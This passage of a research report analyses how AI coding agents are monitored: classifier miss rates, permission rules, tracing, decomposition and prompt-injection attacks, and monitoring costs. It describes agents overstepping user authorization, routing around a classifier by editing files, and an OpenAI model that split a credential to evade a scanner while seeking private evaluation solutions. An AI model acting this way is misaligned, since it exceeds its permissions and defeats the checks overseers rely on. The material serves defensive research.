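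The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so the miss rate may be higher on new ones.

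In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. It tended to count a vaguely related request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

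### Users against the classifier

For the August 2026 announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

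These figures are consistent with the other counts Anthropic published. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. It follows that the classifier and the testers both caught 137 commands and both missed 110.

The testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is good evidence that people stop reading repeated approval requests.

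The study is weaker evidence about how a developer would behave on a real project. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. The planted command was also unrelated to the tester's request, which probably made it easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with requests. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-positive rate for either side.

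Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company and one of two outside companies that ran further tests for Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding traces. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

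The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test therefore mostly measured the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about the classifier.

### The stress test with 81% misses

The highest published miss rate, 81%, comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave 128 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, asking it to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something the user had not authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of them.

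The exempt calls explain part of this. The agent made 93 of its changes with file-editing tools inside the project, where the classifier never checks. Of these edits, 51 were unauthorized, and all went through. But even among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions, or 70%. The exemption therefore accounts for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the overall miss rate and Anthropic's 17%.

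The design of the test explains much more, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. In one task, the user wants to cancel `job-dev-4812-a`, and the agent must leave `job-dev-4812-s` alone. Only the job records show which jobs the request covers, and the classifier never sees them because they arrive as tool results. The classifier seems to have relied on how drastic a command looked. It missed 94% of the unauthorized actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broadest, though differences between the tasks explain part of that gap.

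The tasks also gave the agent unusual ways to avoid the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line program, it often edited a file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and this counted in the test as canceling the job or deleting the object. On many real systems, editing the list would delete nothing. But some firms manage their servers through configuration files that other software applies automatically, and on those systems an edit can do as much damage as a command. The task most affected was deleting stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would be 64%.

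In this test, auto mode also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions that the classifier judged, or 32%, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's traffic. More than half of these false alarms came from restarting services, where the agent often retried a blocked command and each retry counted separately. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

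The table compares the published results for the classifier:

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | not measured | 0.4% |
| Real overreach | 52 | 17% | not measured |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | not measured |
| Commands planted in front of testers | 1,053 | 11% | not measured |
| Stress test, all changes | 253 | 81% | 20% |
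| Stress test, changes the classifier judged | 160 | 70% | 32% |

The low and high miss rates are consistent, as Ji and colleagues point out. A classifier that reads only requests and calls can recognize a command that no reasonable user would want, but it is much worse at choosing between two similar targets when the difference depends on records it can't read. They tested the April 2026 version, and the facts that Anthropic has since added might improve the results for code branches. Those facts would help much less with computing jobs, because the state of a code repository doesn't show who owns a job.

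Anthropic still recommends that users manually review high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each call himself when he works on production infrastructure.

### Rules for tool calls

A permission rule compares a call with a fixed pattern, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user. In Claude Code, the pattern can specify a tool, a command, a file path or a web domain. These rules run before the classifier and produce the same result every time, however persuasive the agent is. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use them to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

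Many of the restrictions developers want do not fit such a pattern. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, which contain developers' plain-language instructions for the agent. An LLM identified 870 security rules in them, and two security practitioners checked a sample. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards, the figure was 14% to 17%.

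A pattern can enforce "do not run `rails credentials`", because it names one command. The rules that patterns could not fully express fell into four groups:

| What the rule depends on | Example | Why a pattern falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | the command is identical at other times |
| Content | never commit secrets | the pattern does not inspect what is in the files |
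| Meaning or system state | the backend may read a certain database field but never write to it | a file path does not identify the field |
| Data flow | only calls to the language model may leave the network | a list of approved domains does not show what the data is for |

These percentages do not measure how many of the rules anyone could enforce. Yan did not count hooks, although a developer could write one that scans files for secrets. Yan also rejected any control that would block many safe actions along with the forbidden one, although some firms would accept such a control. The method for finding rules missed about a third of those in the files. The main risk is that a developer who writes "never" in an instruction file cannot tell whether any software will enforce the rule.

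In the invoice run, a rule that blocked `send_email` would stop both the theft in event 5 and the summary in event 6. A rule that required the user's approval for every email would let the user block the theft and allow the summary, provided they read the prompt. An engineering manager at Garner Health similarly configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people on its own.

Rules can also check whether a call has the right form, for example whether it includes every required argument and each has the right type. These checks take almost no compute and catch careless mistakes, but event 5 would pass all of them because it is a valid email.

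### Records below the tool call

A tool log often contains the text of a shell command but not its effects. Suppose that in event 5 the agent runs `python send_report.py` instead of calling `send_email`, and the script uploads customers.csv to an outside server. Different records of that command would contain different evidence:

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool log | the command and any text the script printed | what the script did |
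| OpenTelemetry span | the tool's name, when it started and finished, any error, and which run it belonged to | what the script did, unless the script produces spans of its own |
| Operating-system trace | the Python process, the opening of customers.csv, and the connection to the outside server | the user's request, and normally the contents of an encrypted upload |

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how software runs. Its basic unit, the span, covers one operation and can identify the larger operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents include spans for running an agent and for executing a tool. The links between spans are the main advantage over a plain log. If an agent delegates work to a sub-agent on another machine and the sub-agent sends an email, a monitor can follow the links from the email back to the instruction that led to it. But the software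 that runs the agent has to create the spans, so they leave out anything it doesn't record.

The operating system sits below the agent's software and handles every process, file and network connection on the machine. A tracing program can record this activity even if the agent hides its work inside a script. It would also record a planted script that runs after the agent's trace ends. In the stress test, it would record a change to the list of stored objects whether the agent used the editing tool, which the classifier ignores, or a shell command. It would not show whether the user had authorized the change.

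That missing context is the main weakness of operating-system records. A process that reads customers.csv and connects to an outside server might be stealing the file or making a scheduled backup. AgentSight, a research tool for Linux, tries to supply the context by capturing both the agent's exchanges with its model and the system's events, then linking them. A monitor can then compare the agent's intent with the machine's actions.

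Tracing works only on machines where the operator can install it. If `send_email` runs on another company's server, the local operating system records the connection to that server but not the recipient or the attachment. The tool log is the better record in that case because it contains both as arguments of the call.

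## Harm that no single action shows

The main objection to judging actions one at a time is that each action can be acceptable while the sequence is not. Someone who approved every step of a decomposition attack separately would have approved the attack. Pramod and colleagues put the attacker's aim in terms of probabilities. Let *h* be a harmful goal, m<sub>t</sub> the latest message and τ<sub>t−1</sub> everything before it. The attacker wants messages for which

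P(h | m<sub>t</sub>) ≈ 0, although P(h | τ<sub>t−1</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>) is close to 1.

Events 4 and 5 of the invoice run come close to this, since either call could be routine office work. A monitor can condemn them only with the help of earlier facts:

| Earlier fact | Where it appears | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked only for a summary of this month's invoices | event 1 | the task does not require customer records, so event 4 is out of place |
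| The user named no outside recipient | event 1 | nobody with authority approved the address in event 5 |
| An invoice ordered customers.csv sent to that address | event 3 | both the file and the recipient were a stranger's choice |
| customers.csv contained customer records | result of event 4 | the attachment is sensitive |

If the user had also asked the agent to send the customer list to the firm's auditor at that address, event 5 would be correct with exactly the same arguments. The facts in the table would fit in a few lines however long the trace was, so the difficulty for a monitor is finding them.

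### Monitors for split-up tasks

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, covers 50 agent tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. Splitting the harmful tasks into harmless-looking parts cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Ordinary models acting as monitors distinguished malicious from harmless sequences with up to 86% accuracy, but accuracy dropped drastically when the attacker mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Neither simple prompt changes nor a group of monitors reliably helped.

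Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (not the TraceSafe team) created the DecomposedHarm dataset in 2025 by splitting up tasks adapted from AgentHarm. According to Pramod and colleagues, who reuse it, people checked the splits, and a typical harmful task has seven parts. The 2025 monitors read a list of user messages and tool results, without the agent's replies. After each new entry, the monitor estimates the probability that the whole list is malicious. In one version, it writes up to five guesses about the user's goal, gives each a probability of harm, and uses the highest as its score.

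In the 2025 work, such monitors also performed well when they ran on cheap models. Pramod and colleagues found the same for decomposition attacks. Both of their monitors that read the whole conversation had an AUC of at least 0.90, even with a Qwen3.5 model of 2 billion parameters.

The 2025 accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. Pramod and colleagues ran nine of the 2025 prompts on Gemma 4. With five of them, the model caught 93% to 95% of the decomposition attacks while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces. With the other four, which include worked examples, it gave the top score to between 10% and 31% of harmless traces, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit.

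Unrelated steps also weakened detection much less. The monitors using Gemma lost only 1 to 5 percentage points of recall when harmless requests were inserted into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. Better models probably explain some of the improvement, but the test was also easier, because the 2025 attack alternated harmful and harmless requests throughout.

The objection is weaker on this benchmark than in theory. Even the monitor that read only the agent's current message caught most of the decomposition attacks, so most contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself.

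An attacker can hide a harmful task better by having one agent split it among several sub-agents, so that no sub-agent's trace contains the whole plan. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the agent that assigns the work, since its trace contains every instruction, but they did not test this.

### Collecting evidence or rereading everything

A monitor can reread the whole trace at every action, or keep a shorter record of the relevant facts and judge that. TRACE takes the second approach, compressing long traces for safety checks and bringing together evidence from distant steps.

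The best evidence for keeping such a record comes from a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland, in which a coding agent spread a covert task over several pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). A monitor that tracked suspicious links from one pull request to the next did much better than monitors that simply received more of the history, which did poorly. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, reports that the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection fell from 93% to 47% when this tracker was part of a group of monitors.

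A shorter record can omit evidence that matters later, because software must select what to keep before the run ends. After event 3 of the invoice run, a careless summary might include only the fact that the agent had read invoice 0417. The monitor would then have to evaluate event 5 without the planted line.

Pramod and colleagues tested a version of evidence collection on short traces, using a monitor that scores extracted quotations instead of the trace itself. On decomposition attacks, it matched the action monitor that read the whole conversation when both monitors used Gemma, but did worse when both used Qwen3.6 (an AUC of 0.919 against 0.962). The agent's messages and the tool results averaged only about 1,400 tokens per trace, so there was almost nothing to gain from shortening them.

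### Long traces

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on much longer traces. They adapted ideas from RULER, a benchmark that checks whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long document. They started with runs in which an agent reads a user's email to work out how much she owes her friends, then pays them. They lengthened these runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding irrelevant searches of emails and files, and planted a violation near the beginning, middle or end.

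| Test | What the monitor must do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | find the correct value earlier in the trace | the agent pays an email address that differs by one letter from the user's |
| Tracking | connect a role with a person | a file names Jake as logistics lead, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Structuring | add up several actions | the agent makes three payments of $3,100 in place of one prohibited payment of $9,500 |
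| Constraints | apply an earlier restriction | the user allows payments only for the resort, but the agent uses the dining budget |

The structuring test is the purest case of harm that no single action shows, since each payment would be allowed alone.

The monitors scored each trace from 1 to 5, and Yang and colleagues compared the average scores of violating traces and matching harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor, the difference shrank to almost zero in traces longer than 50,000 tokens. Often the problem was that monitors were too suspicious, and in traces longer than 30,000 tokens they could score the harmless versions higher than the violating ones.

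In their alternative, one model call reads the full trace and lists the relevant facts in neutral language, and a separate call scores only that list, which they call a ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, the difference in scores stayed above 1.5 points on most of the tests, even in the longest traces.

The neutral language also avoided refusals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to judge the structuring cases directly, it refused 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the length of the trace, often apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. But the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with the payments, and the second call then scored them too low.

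The comparison also favors the ledger because Yang and colleagues wrote a separate fact-finding prompt for each type of violation but gave the ordinary monitor only a general instruction to look for concerning behavior. The ordinary monitor's prompt also said that actions without explicit authorization are not suspicious, which could easily lead it to accept a payment from the wrong budget. The results are good evidence that a vague prompt works badly on long traces, but weaker evidence that a monitor must fail if it rereads everything, because nobody gave the ordinary monitor equally specific instructions.

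Xu's experiments suggest that such instructions matter a great deal. The monitors had to decide whether an agent serving several customers had given one of them another's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. Nine models, mostly of the GPT-4o generation or earlier, averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged), although a 20-line program made no mistakes. In a follow-up, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for its field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

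When the leaked value is an ordinary-looking address, even a perfect reader of the trace cannot tell whose it is. Xu gives the limit for any monitor that reads a single trace as

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much harmful traces differ from harmless ones. It is 0 if the two kinds look identical, and the best possible result is then 50%, the same as guessing. Six models judged every case correctly when they received the customer's stored record and a rule for comparing it with the reply. With the record but no rule, they averaged 68.2%.

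A monitor may therefore need both earlier events and facts from outside the trace. For example, the trace of the invoice run does not show whether the outside address belongs to a trusted supplier, but the firm's contact list might.

### Finding the risky step

A monitor that recognizes a bad run can still fail to identify the action it should have stopped. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 596 traces averaging 24 steps. The agent's failures in these traces occur without an attack or other outside pressure, as when it books a hotel although the user only wanted a comparison. Models read each complete trace and had to decide whether it was unsafe, which steps were risky, and which of 12 types of failure had occurred.

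| Task | Best model score (F1 × 100) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the trace as safe or unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 60.7 | 89.6 |
| Find the risky steps and name the type of failure | 37.9 | 73.2 |

The last row gives the benchmark's strict score. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.7. The 37.9 comes from a run of the same model without extended reasoning. Letting models reason more did not reliably improve their results.

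A blocking monitor can stop a payment without naming the type of failure, so the strict score overstates the problem for such a monitor. The score for finding the step is more relevant, but it is lenient because any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. In the invoice run, a model that marked event 2 would get credit for finding event 5. The gap between models and people may also be larger here than on ordinary traces, because the benchmark kept only traces that all three human annotators had accepted.

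Wang and colleagues also cut the risky traces off just after the first risky action, which makes the test closer to monitoring an agent during a run. GPT-5.5 had the best score for classifying these partial traces, 64.4. Its published results imply that it flagged about 45% of the risky traces and 13% of the harmless ones.

Part of the decline on partial traces occurs because models flag traces less readily. On complete traces, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 88% of the risky ones and flagged 24% of the safe ones. On partial traces, the figures were about 40% and 7%. Partial traces also contain less evidence, because the consequences of a mistake often appear later.

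These results may not carry over to deliberate attacks. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, points out that most datasets that label individual steps cover other failures, such as procedural mistakes or misbehavior that originates in the agent.

### OpenAI's move to whole-session monitoring

An agent that works for days has many chances to assemble something forbidden from permitted parts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. While trying to solve a problem, the model attempted to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation software. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its code ran, so the credential never appeared in one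 piece.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added the monitor described earlier, which reviews the whole session and can pause it. It also created new tests from failures it had observed and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access.

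This account is good evidence that checks on single actions failed in a real deployment, but much weaker evidence about how well the replacement works. OpenAI published no detection or false-positive rates, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behavior in the replays. OpenAI also changed the model and the monitor together, so better training may explain the quiet weeks that followed as much as the new monitor does. The report of no serious circumvention applies only to this deployment, since the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month.

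The credential case may also have been easier to catch than it sounds. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting around the scanner. Even without those statements, a monitor with a record of the blocked attempt would have had good reason to flag the next command.

### One action to decide on, with the earlier events in view

A monitor can consider earlier events and still judge one action at a time. *StepGuard* gives its guard the proposed action and everything that led up to it, which is the same input TS-Bench uses to judge a call before it runs. At event 5, such a monitor uses events 1 to 4 as evidence but decides only whether one email may go out.

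*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to time these decisions. Before each action, the guard can let the agent continue, pause the task to ask a question, or stop the action. The training data marks when the risk first becomes visible, which action breaks the rules, and the last action at which stopping would still prevent the harm. The guard earns a reward for letting the agent continue while no risk is visible. Once a risk is visible, asking earns the most while a question could still help, and at the last opportunity only stopping earns a reward. In the invoice run, a well-timed guard might ask the user about event 4, but it would have to stop event 5.

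Gu and colleagues tested it on 4,033 traces from five benchmarks:

| Guard | Unsafe traces stopped in time | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 72% | 20% |
| StepGuard | 67% | 22% |
| AgentDoG | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted as a monitor | 82% | 18% |

The smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last possible moment, or one action before it, in 59% of the unsafe traces in the timing test. It intervened earlier in about 20% and too late or never in 21%. In another test, on 327 pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task, it classified both runs correctly in 76% of pairs. The untrained Qwen3-4B did so in only 36%, mostly because it often flagged both runs.

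Flagging a fifth of harmless traces would still be far too disruptive for most operators. The study also doesn't test the guard without the earlier events, so it can't show how much they contribute. Pramod and colleagues do make that comparison. With Gemma, their action monitor caught more attacks of both kinds when it read the whole conversation than when it read only the current message.

The evidence supports having the monitor judge one action at a time, but also consider what came before it. On short traces, the monitor can read everything. On long ones, it probably needs a record of the user's requests and restrictions, any earlier blocked attempts, and where the important arguments came from, along with specific instructions to compare the proposed action with that record.

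## What finer monitoring costs

A monitor that evaluates each action against everything before it has to reread the early events each time, which uses compute. Finer monitoring may also make the agent wait for a verdict before it acts, and it requires people to review false alarms and the operator to store the records. These demands don't rise together. Checking every action instead of the finished trace multiplies the compute but hardly changes the storage, and a monitor that runs in the background doesn't delay the agent however much it reads.

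### Tokens read and written

Pramod and colleagues price a monitor by the tokens it reads and writes. Let *C* be the set of scoring points, V<sub>t</sub> the text the monitor reads at point *t*, o<sub>t</sub> the explanation and score it writes there, and ℓ a length in tokens. The cost of one trace is then

Cost = κ<sub>in</sub> × Σ<sub>t∈C</sub> ℓ(V<sub>t</sub>) + κ<sub>out</sub> × N<sub>s</sub> × Σ<sub>t∈C</sub> ℓ(o<sub>t</sub>).

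The prices of one input token and one output token are κ<sub>in</sub> and κ<sub>out</sub>. Each price differs by roughly a factor of ten between large and small models. The monitor averages N<sub>s</sub> scores at each point. N<sub>s</sub> multiplies only the output cost, since a model can read a text once and write several answers to it.

How fast the first sum grows depends on what the monitor reads and how often it runs. A monitor that reads only the current message reads each message at most once, so doubling the length of a run doubles the sum. If the monitor rereads the whole history each time it runs, doubling the length roughly quadruples the sum.

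Take a run of 50 actions in which each action and its result add 2,000 tokens, so that the context grows evenly to 100,000. One read of the finished trace costs 100,000 input tokens. Rereading the full history at every action costs

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000.

The table compares these with other arrangements for the same run.

| What the monitor reads | Input tokens | Multiple of one read | Earliest alarm about a bad action |
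|---|---|---|---|
| The finished trace, once | 100,000 | 1 | after the run |
| Full history, every ten actions | 300,000 | 3 | up to nine actions later |
| The last five actions, at every action | 480,000 | 4.8 | before the action runs |
| Full history without tool results, at every action | about 870,000 | 8.7 | before the action runs |
| Full history, at every action | 2,550,000 | 25.5 | before the action runs |
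| Full history, at every action, with caching | equivalent to 345,000 | 3.5 | before the action runs |
| Full history, at every token the agent writes | about 1 billion | 10,000 | while the agent writes the call |
| The agent's own hidden states, at every token | none | 0 | while the agent writes the call |

The 25-fold increase looks less extreme next to the number of tokens the agent itself reads. The agent loop sends the whole context to the model on every pass, so the agent reads about 2.5 million tokens too. A monitor that uses the same model and reads everything at every action would roughly double the input cost of the run.

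The simplest way to save money is to show the monitor only the most recent actions, which works when the relevant facts are recent. In the invoice run, the last five actions include the planted line. If the agent had searched 40 other files between reading that invoice and sending the email, the monitor would no longer see the line. Adding the user's original request to every check costs little and would still let the monitor see that the user never asked for the email. The row without tool results assumes that these results make up about two thirds of the text, excluding the initial prompt, as they did in the ComplexMCP runs. Claude Code's classifier omits tool results for security reasons, and this also makes each check cheaper.

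With caching, the model's software keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each new check processes only what the agent has added. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, 100,000 tokens are charged at full price and the other 2,450,000 at a tenth of it. Caching works because a trace grows at the end, so the saving disappears when the beginning changes. This happens, for example, when the agent's software replaces old history with a summary, or when a monitor rewrites its own list of evidence before each check.

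An activation probe makes it practical to score every token, because the agent's model already computes the hidden states. If a hidden state has 5,000 numbers, a simple probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token, or 500 million for a 100,000-token trace. A model that uses 20 billion parameters per token needs roughly 20 billion multiplications per token, so running the probe over the entire trace takes less computation than one more token from the agent. An operator without access to the agent's internals can use a separate observer model, as TRACES does, but that model has to read all 100,000 tokens once.

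Among monitors that read text, one that reviews only the finished trace uses the least compute, but it can't intervene while the agent is working. If the agent steals a file in action 10 of 50, it takes another 40 actions before the review starts. If the agent works for several days, the operator could learn of the theft days after it happened.

### Longer reasoning, more samples and bigger models

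Once caching has reduced the cost of the monitor's input, its output can become the larger expense. Pramod and colleagues ran four prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80 with Gemma and by 38 to 113 with Qwen3.6. The largest increase was from 156 to 17,577 tokens per trace. As shown earlier, reasoning slightly improved detection with Gemma and slightly worsened it with Qwen3.6.

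In the 50-action example, a monitor that writes 100 tokens per check writes 5,000 in total. If reasoning multiplies that total by 50 and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the output costs as much as 1.25 million input tokens. That is more than three times the cost of reading the full history with caching.

The prompt that lists guesses about the user's goal used even more output tokens, about 52,600 per trace with Qwen3.6. Its AUC on decomposition attacks was 0.965, compared with 0.966 for a much simpler prompt.

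Extra reasoning can also break a monitor without any visible error. When Pramod and colleagues left Qwen3.6's built-in reasoning on, the model ran out of output tokens before it wrote a score, and their software recorded the missing scores as the lowest possible value. The AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500, no better than random guessing, while the output rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens per trace. They recommend counting how many different scores a monitor produces, which requires no labeled data; here the count fell from 303 to 10.

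Averaging several scores has a clearer purpose, which is to give the operator more thresholds to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one whole-number score per message. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless traces, over the 10% limit. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged no harmless traces but caught just 55% of the harmful ones. An average of five scores can fall between 9 and 10, where a better threshold might lie. But GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single scores and caught 96% of the harmful traces, so some models don't need the averaging.

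Whether a smaller model is good enough depends on the attack. The table shows the action monitor's recall with four sizes of Qwen3.5, at a false-positive rate of at most 10% per trace.

| Parameters | Recall, decomposition | Recall, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% |

An operator who mainly worries about users splitting up harmful tasks could save a lot of money with the 4-billion-parameter model, but it would miss a quarter of the injection attacks. It may also be better to spend money on different monitors than on several copies of one. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Koran and colleagues in which combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times the improvement of combining three copies of one.

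### Delay before an action runs

A blocking monitor that takes two seconds per check adds 100 seconds to a run of 50 actions. If only ten of the actions are consequential and the monitor skips the rest, the delay falls to 20 seconds. But an unchecked read can be the first half of a theft, like event 4 in the invoice run.

The operator can avoid most of this trade-off by checking reads in the background. The agent opens customers.csv without waiting, and the monitor assesses that read while the agent prepares its next step. The software holds the email in event 5 until the monitor has assessed both events. This delays only actions that have effects outside the agent's own context, but it doesn't prevent harm from the read itself.

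A longer verdict also takes more time, because a model writes its tokens one after another. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier writes a single token, so most calls wait only for the classifier to read its input. Scoring tokens as the agent writes them can save a little more time, because most of the checking is finished when the call is complete.

Waiting for a person takes far longer than waiting for a model. If a monitor pauses a run at two in the morning and nobody is on duty, the agent may be idle until the office opens at nine. A false alarm then wastes seven hours, which is a strong reason to let agents retry in a safer way before the software calls someone.

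### Storage

Text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, the 100,000-token trace needs 400 kilobytes, and 10,000 such runs a day produce about 4 gigabytes. Careless logging can multiply this. If the software saves the complete prompt each time it calls the model, it stores the early events up to 50 times, and the same runs take about 100 gigabytes a day.

Internal activations are much larger. If one layer's hidden states contain 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, they take up 10 kilobytes per token, 1 gigabyte per run and 10 terabytes per day. An operator can store only the probe's scores, which take up very little space, and recompute the hidden states from the stored text for the few runs that need another look.

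Pramod and colleagues saved every score from every monitor, so they could later test any threshold or measure without running a model again. A firm that does the same can find out in minutes how many more alarms a lower threshold would have raised last month.

The greater drawback of storing logs is the risk that someone will steal the data. A full log of the invoice run contains the customer records that the monitor is supposed to protect, so an attacker who gains access to the log can take them without using the agent. Shortening or deleting sensitive fields reduces that risk but removes evidence a reviewer may need to tell a theft from a routine email.

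### The review load

Harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, so even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, all per action, then the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Anthropic's results imply that Claude Code's classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. In a million actions, the classifier would flag 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 340 hours.

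Better recall would barely help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions at the same false-positive rate, only 2.4% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,000 harmless actions.

Harm is less rare when counted by run than by action. The same million actions form 20,000 runs of 50 actions, and if each harmful action is in a different run, 1 run in 200 is harmful. A whole-trace monitor with 83% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% per trace would raise 199 false alarms, and 29% of its alarms would be correct. This doesn't prove that whole-trace monitors need less review, because the false-positive rates in the two examples are not equally easy to reach. Each whole-trace alarm also takes longer to check, because the reviewer must find the harmful action in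 a trace of 100,000 tokens, while an alarm on one action shows where to start.

Claude Code avoids most of this work by returning alarms to the agent and involving people only after repeated blocks. That suits a monitor meant mainly to prevent damage, but an operator who suspects deliberate misconduct can't rely on the agent to handle the alarms.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor examines everything and a more expensive one examines only what the first has flagged. If the first stage costs c<sub>1</sub> per case and flags a share *q*, and the second costs c<sub>2</sub>, the expected cost per case is

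E[cost] = c<sub>1</sub> + q × c<sub>2</sub>.

The first stage of Claude Code's classifier flags 8.5% of harmless calls, which make up nearly all the traffic. If checking a call cost 1 unit in the first stage and 10 in the second, the average cost would be 1 + 0.085 × 10 = 1.85 units per call, compared with 10 for running the second stage on every call. The saving depends on the first stage flagging few calls. If it flagged 90% of them, the two stages together would also cost an average of 10 units per call.

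The table applies Anthropic's published rates for the two stages to the same million actions, 100 of them harmful.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage clears 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the correct ones, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In this example, it removes roughly 7,800 false alarms for each additional harmful action it lets through. That is worthwhile if a miss means a lost branch of test code, but it may not be if a miss means a deleted production database. An operator could therefore send flagged calls that risk that kind of damage to a person even when the second stage clears them.

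A cascade can't catch harmful actions that its first stage misses unless it also examines some of the unflagged ones. Sending a random 5% of unflagged actions to the second stage would raise the average cost in the example from 1.85 to about 2.3 units. This would rarely catch an attack, because the first stage misses about seven harmful actions in a million, and the sample would include only one of them in about every three million actions. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the first stage misses, but when harm is this rare, a reliable estimate takes a long time.

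Developers increasingly use activation probes as the first stage of monitoring. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described cascades that start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probes read all layers of the model, cover both the request and the answer, and target chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, cover only the input, and target cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested. Both systems are designed to detect misuse by people and don't address the possibility that a model in training might learn to evade the probes.

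### OpenAI's internal monitoring

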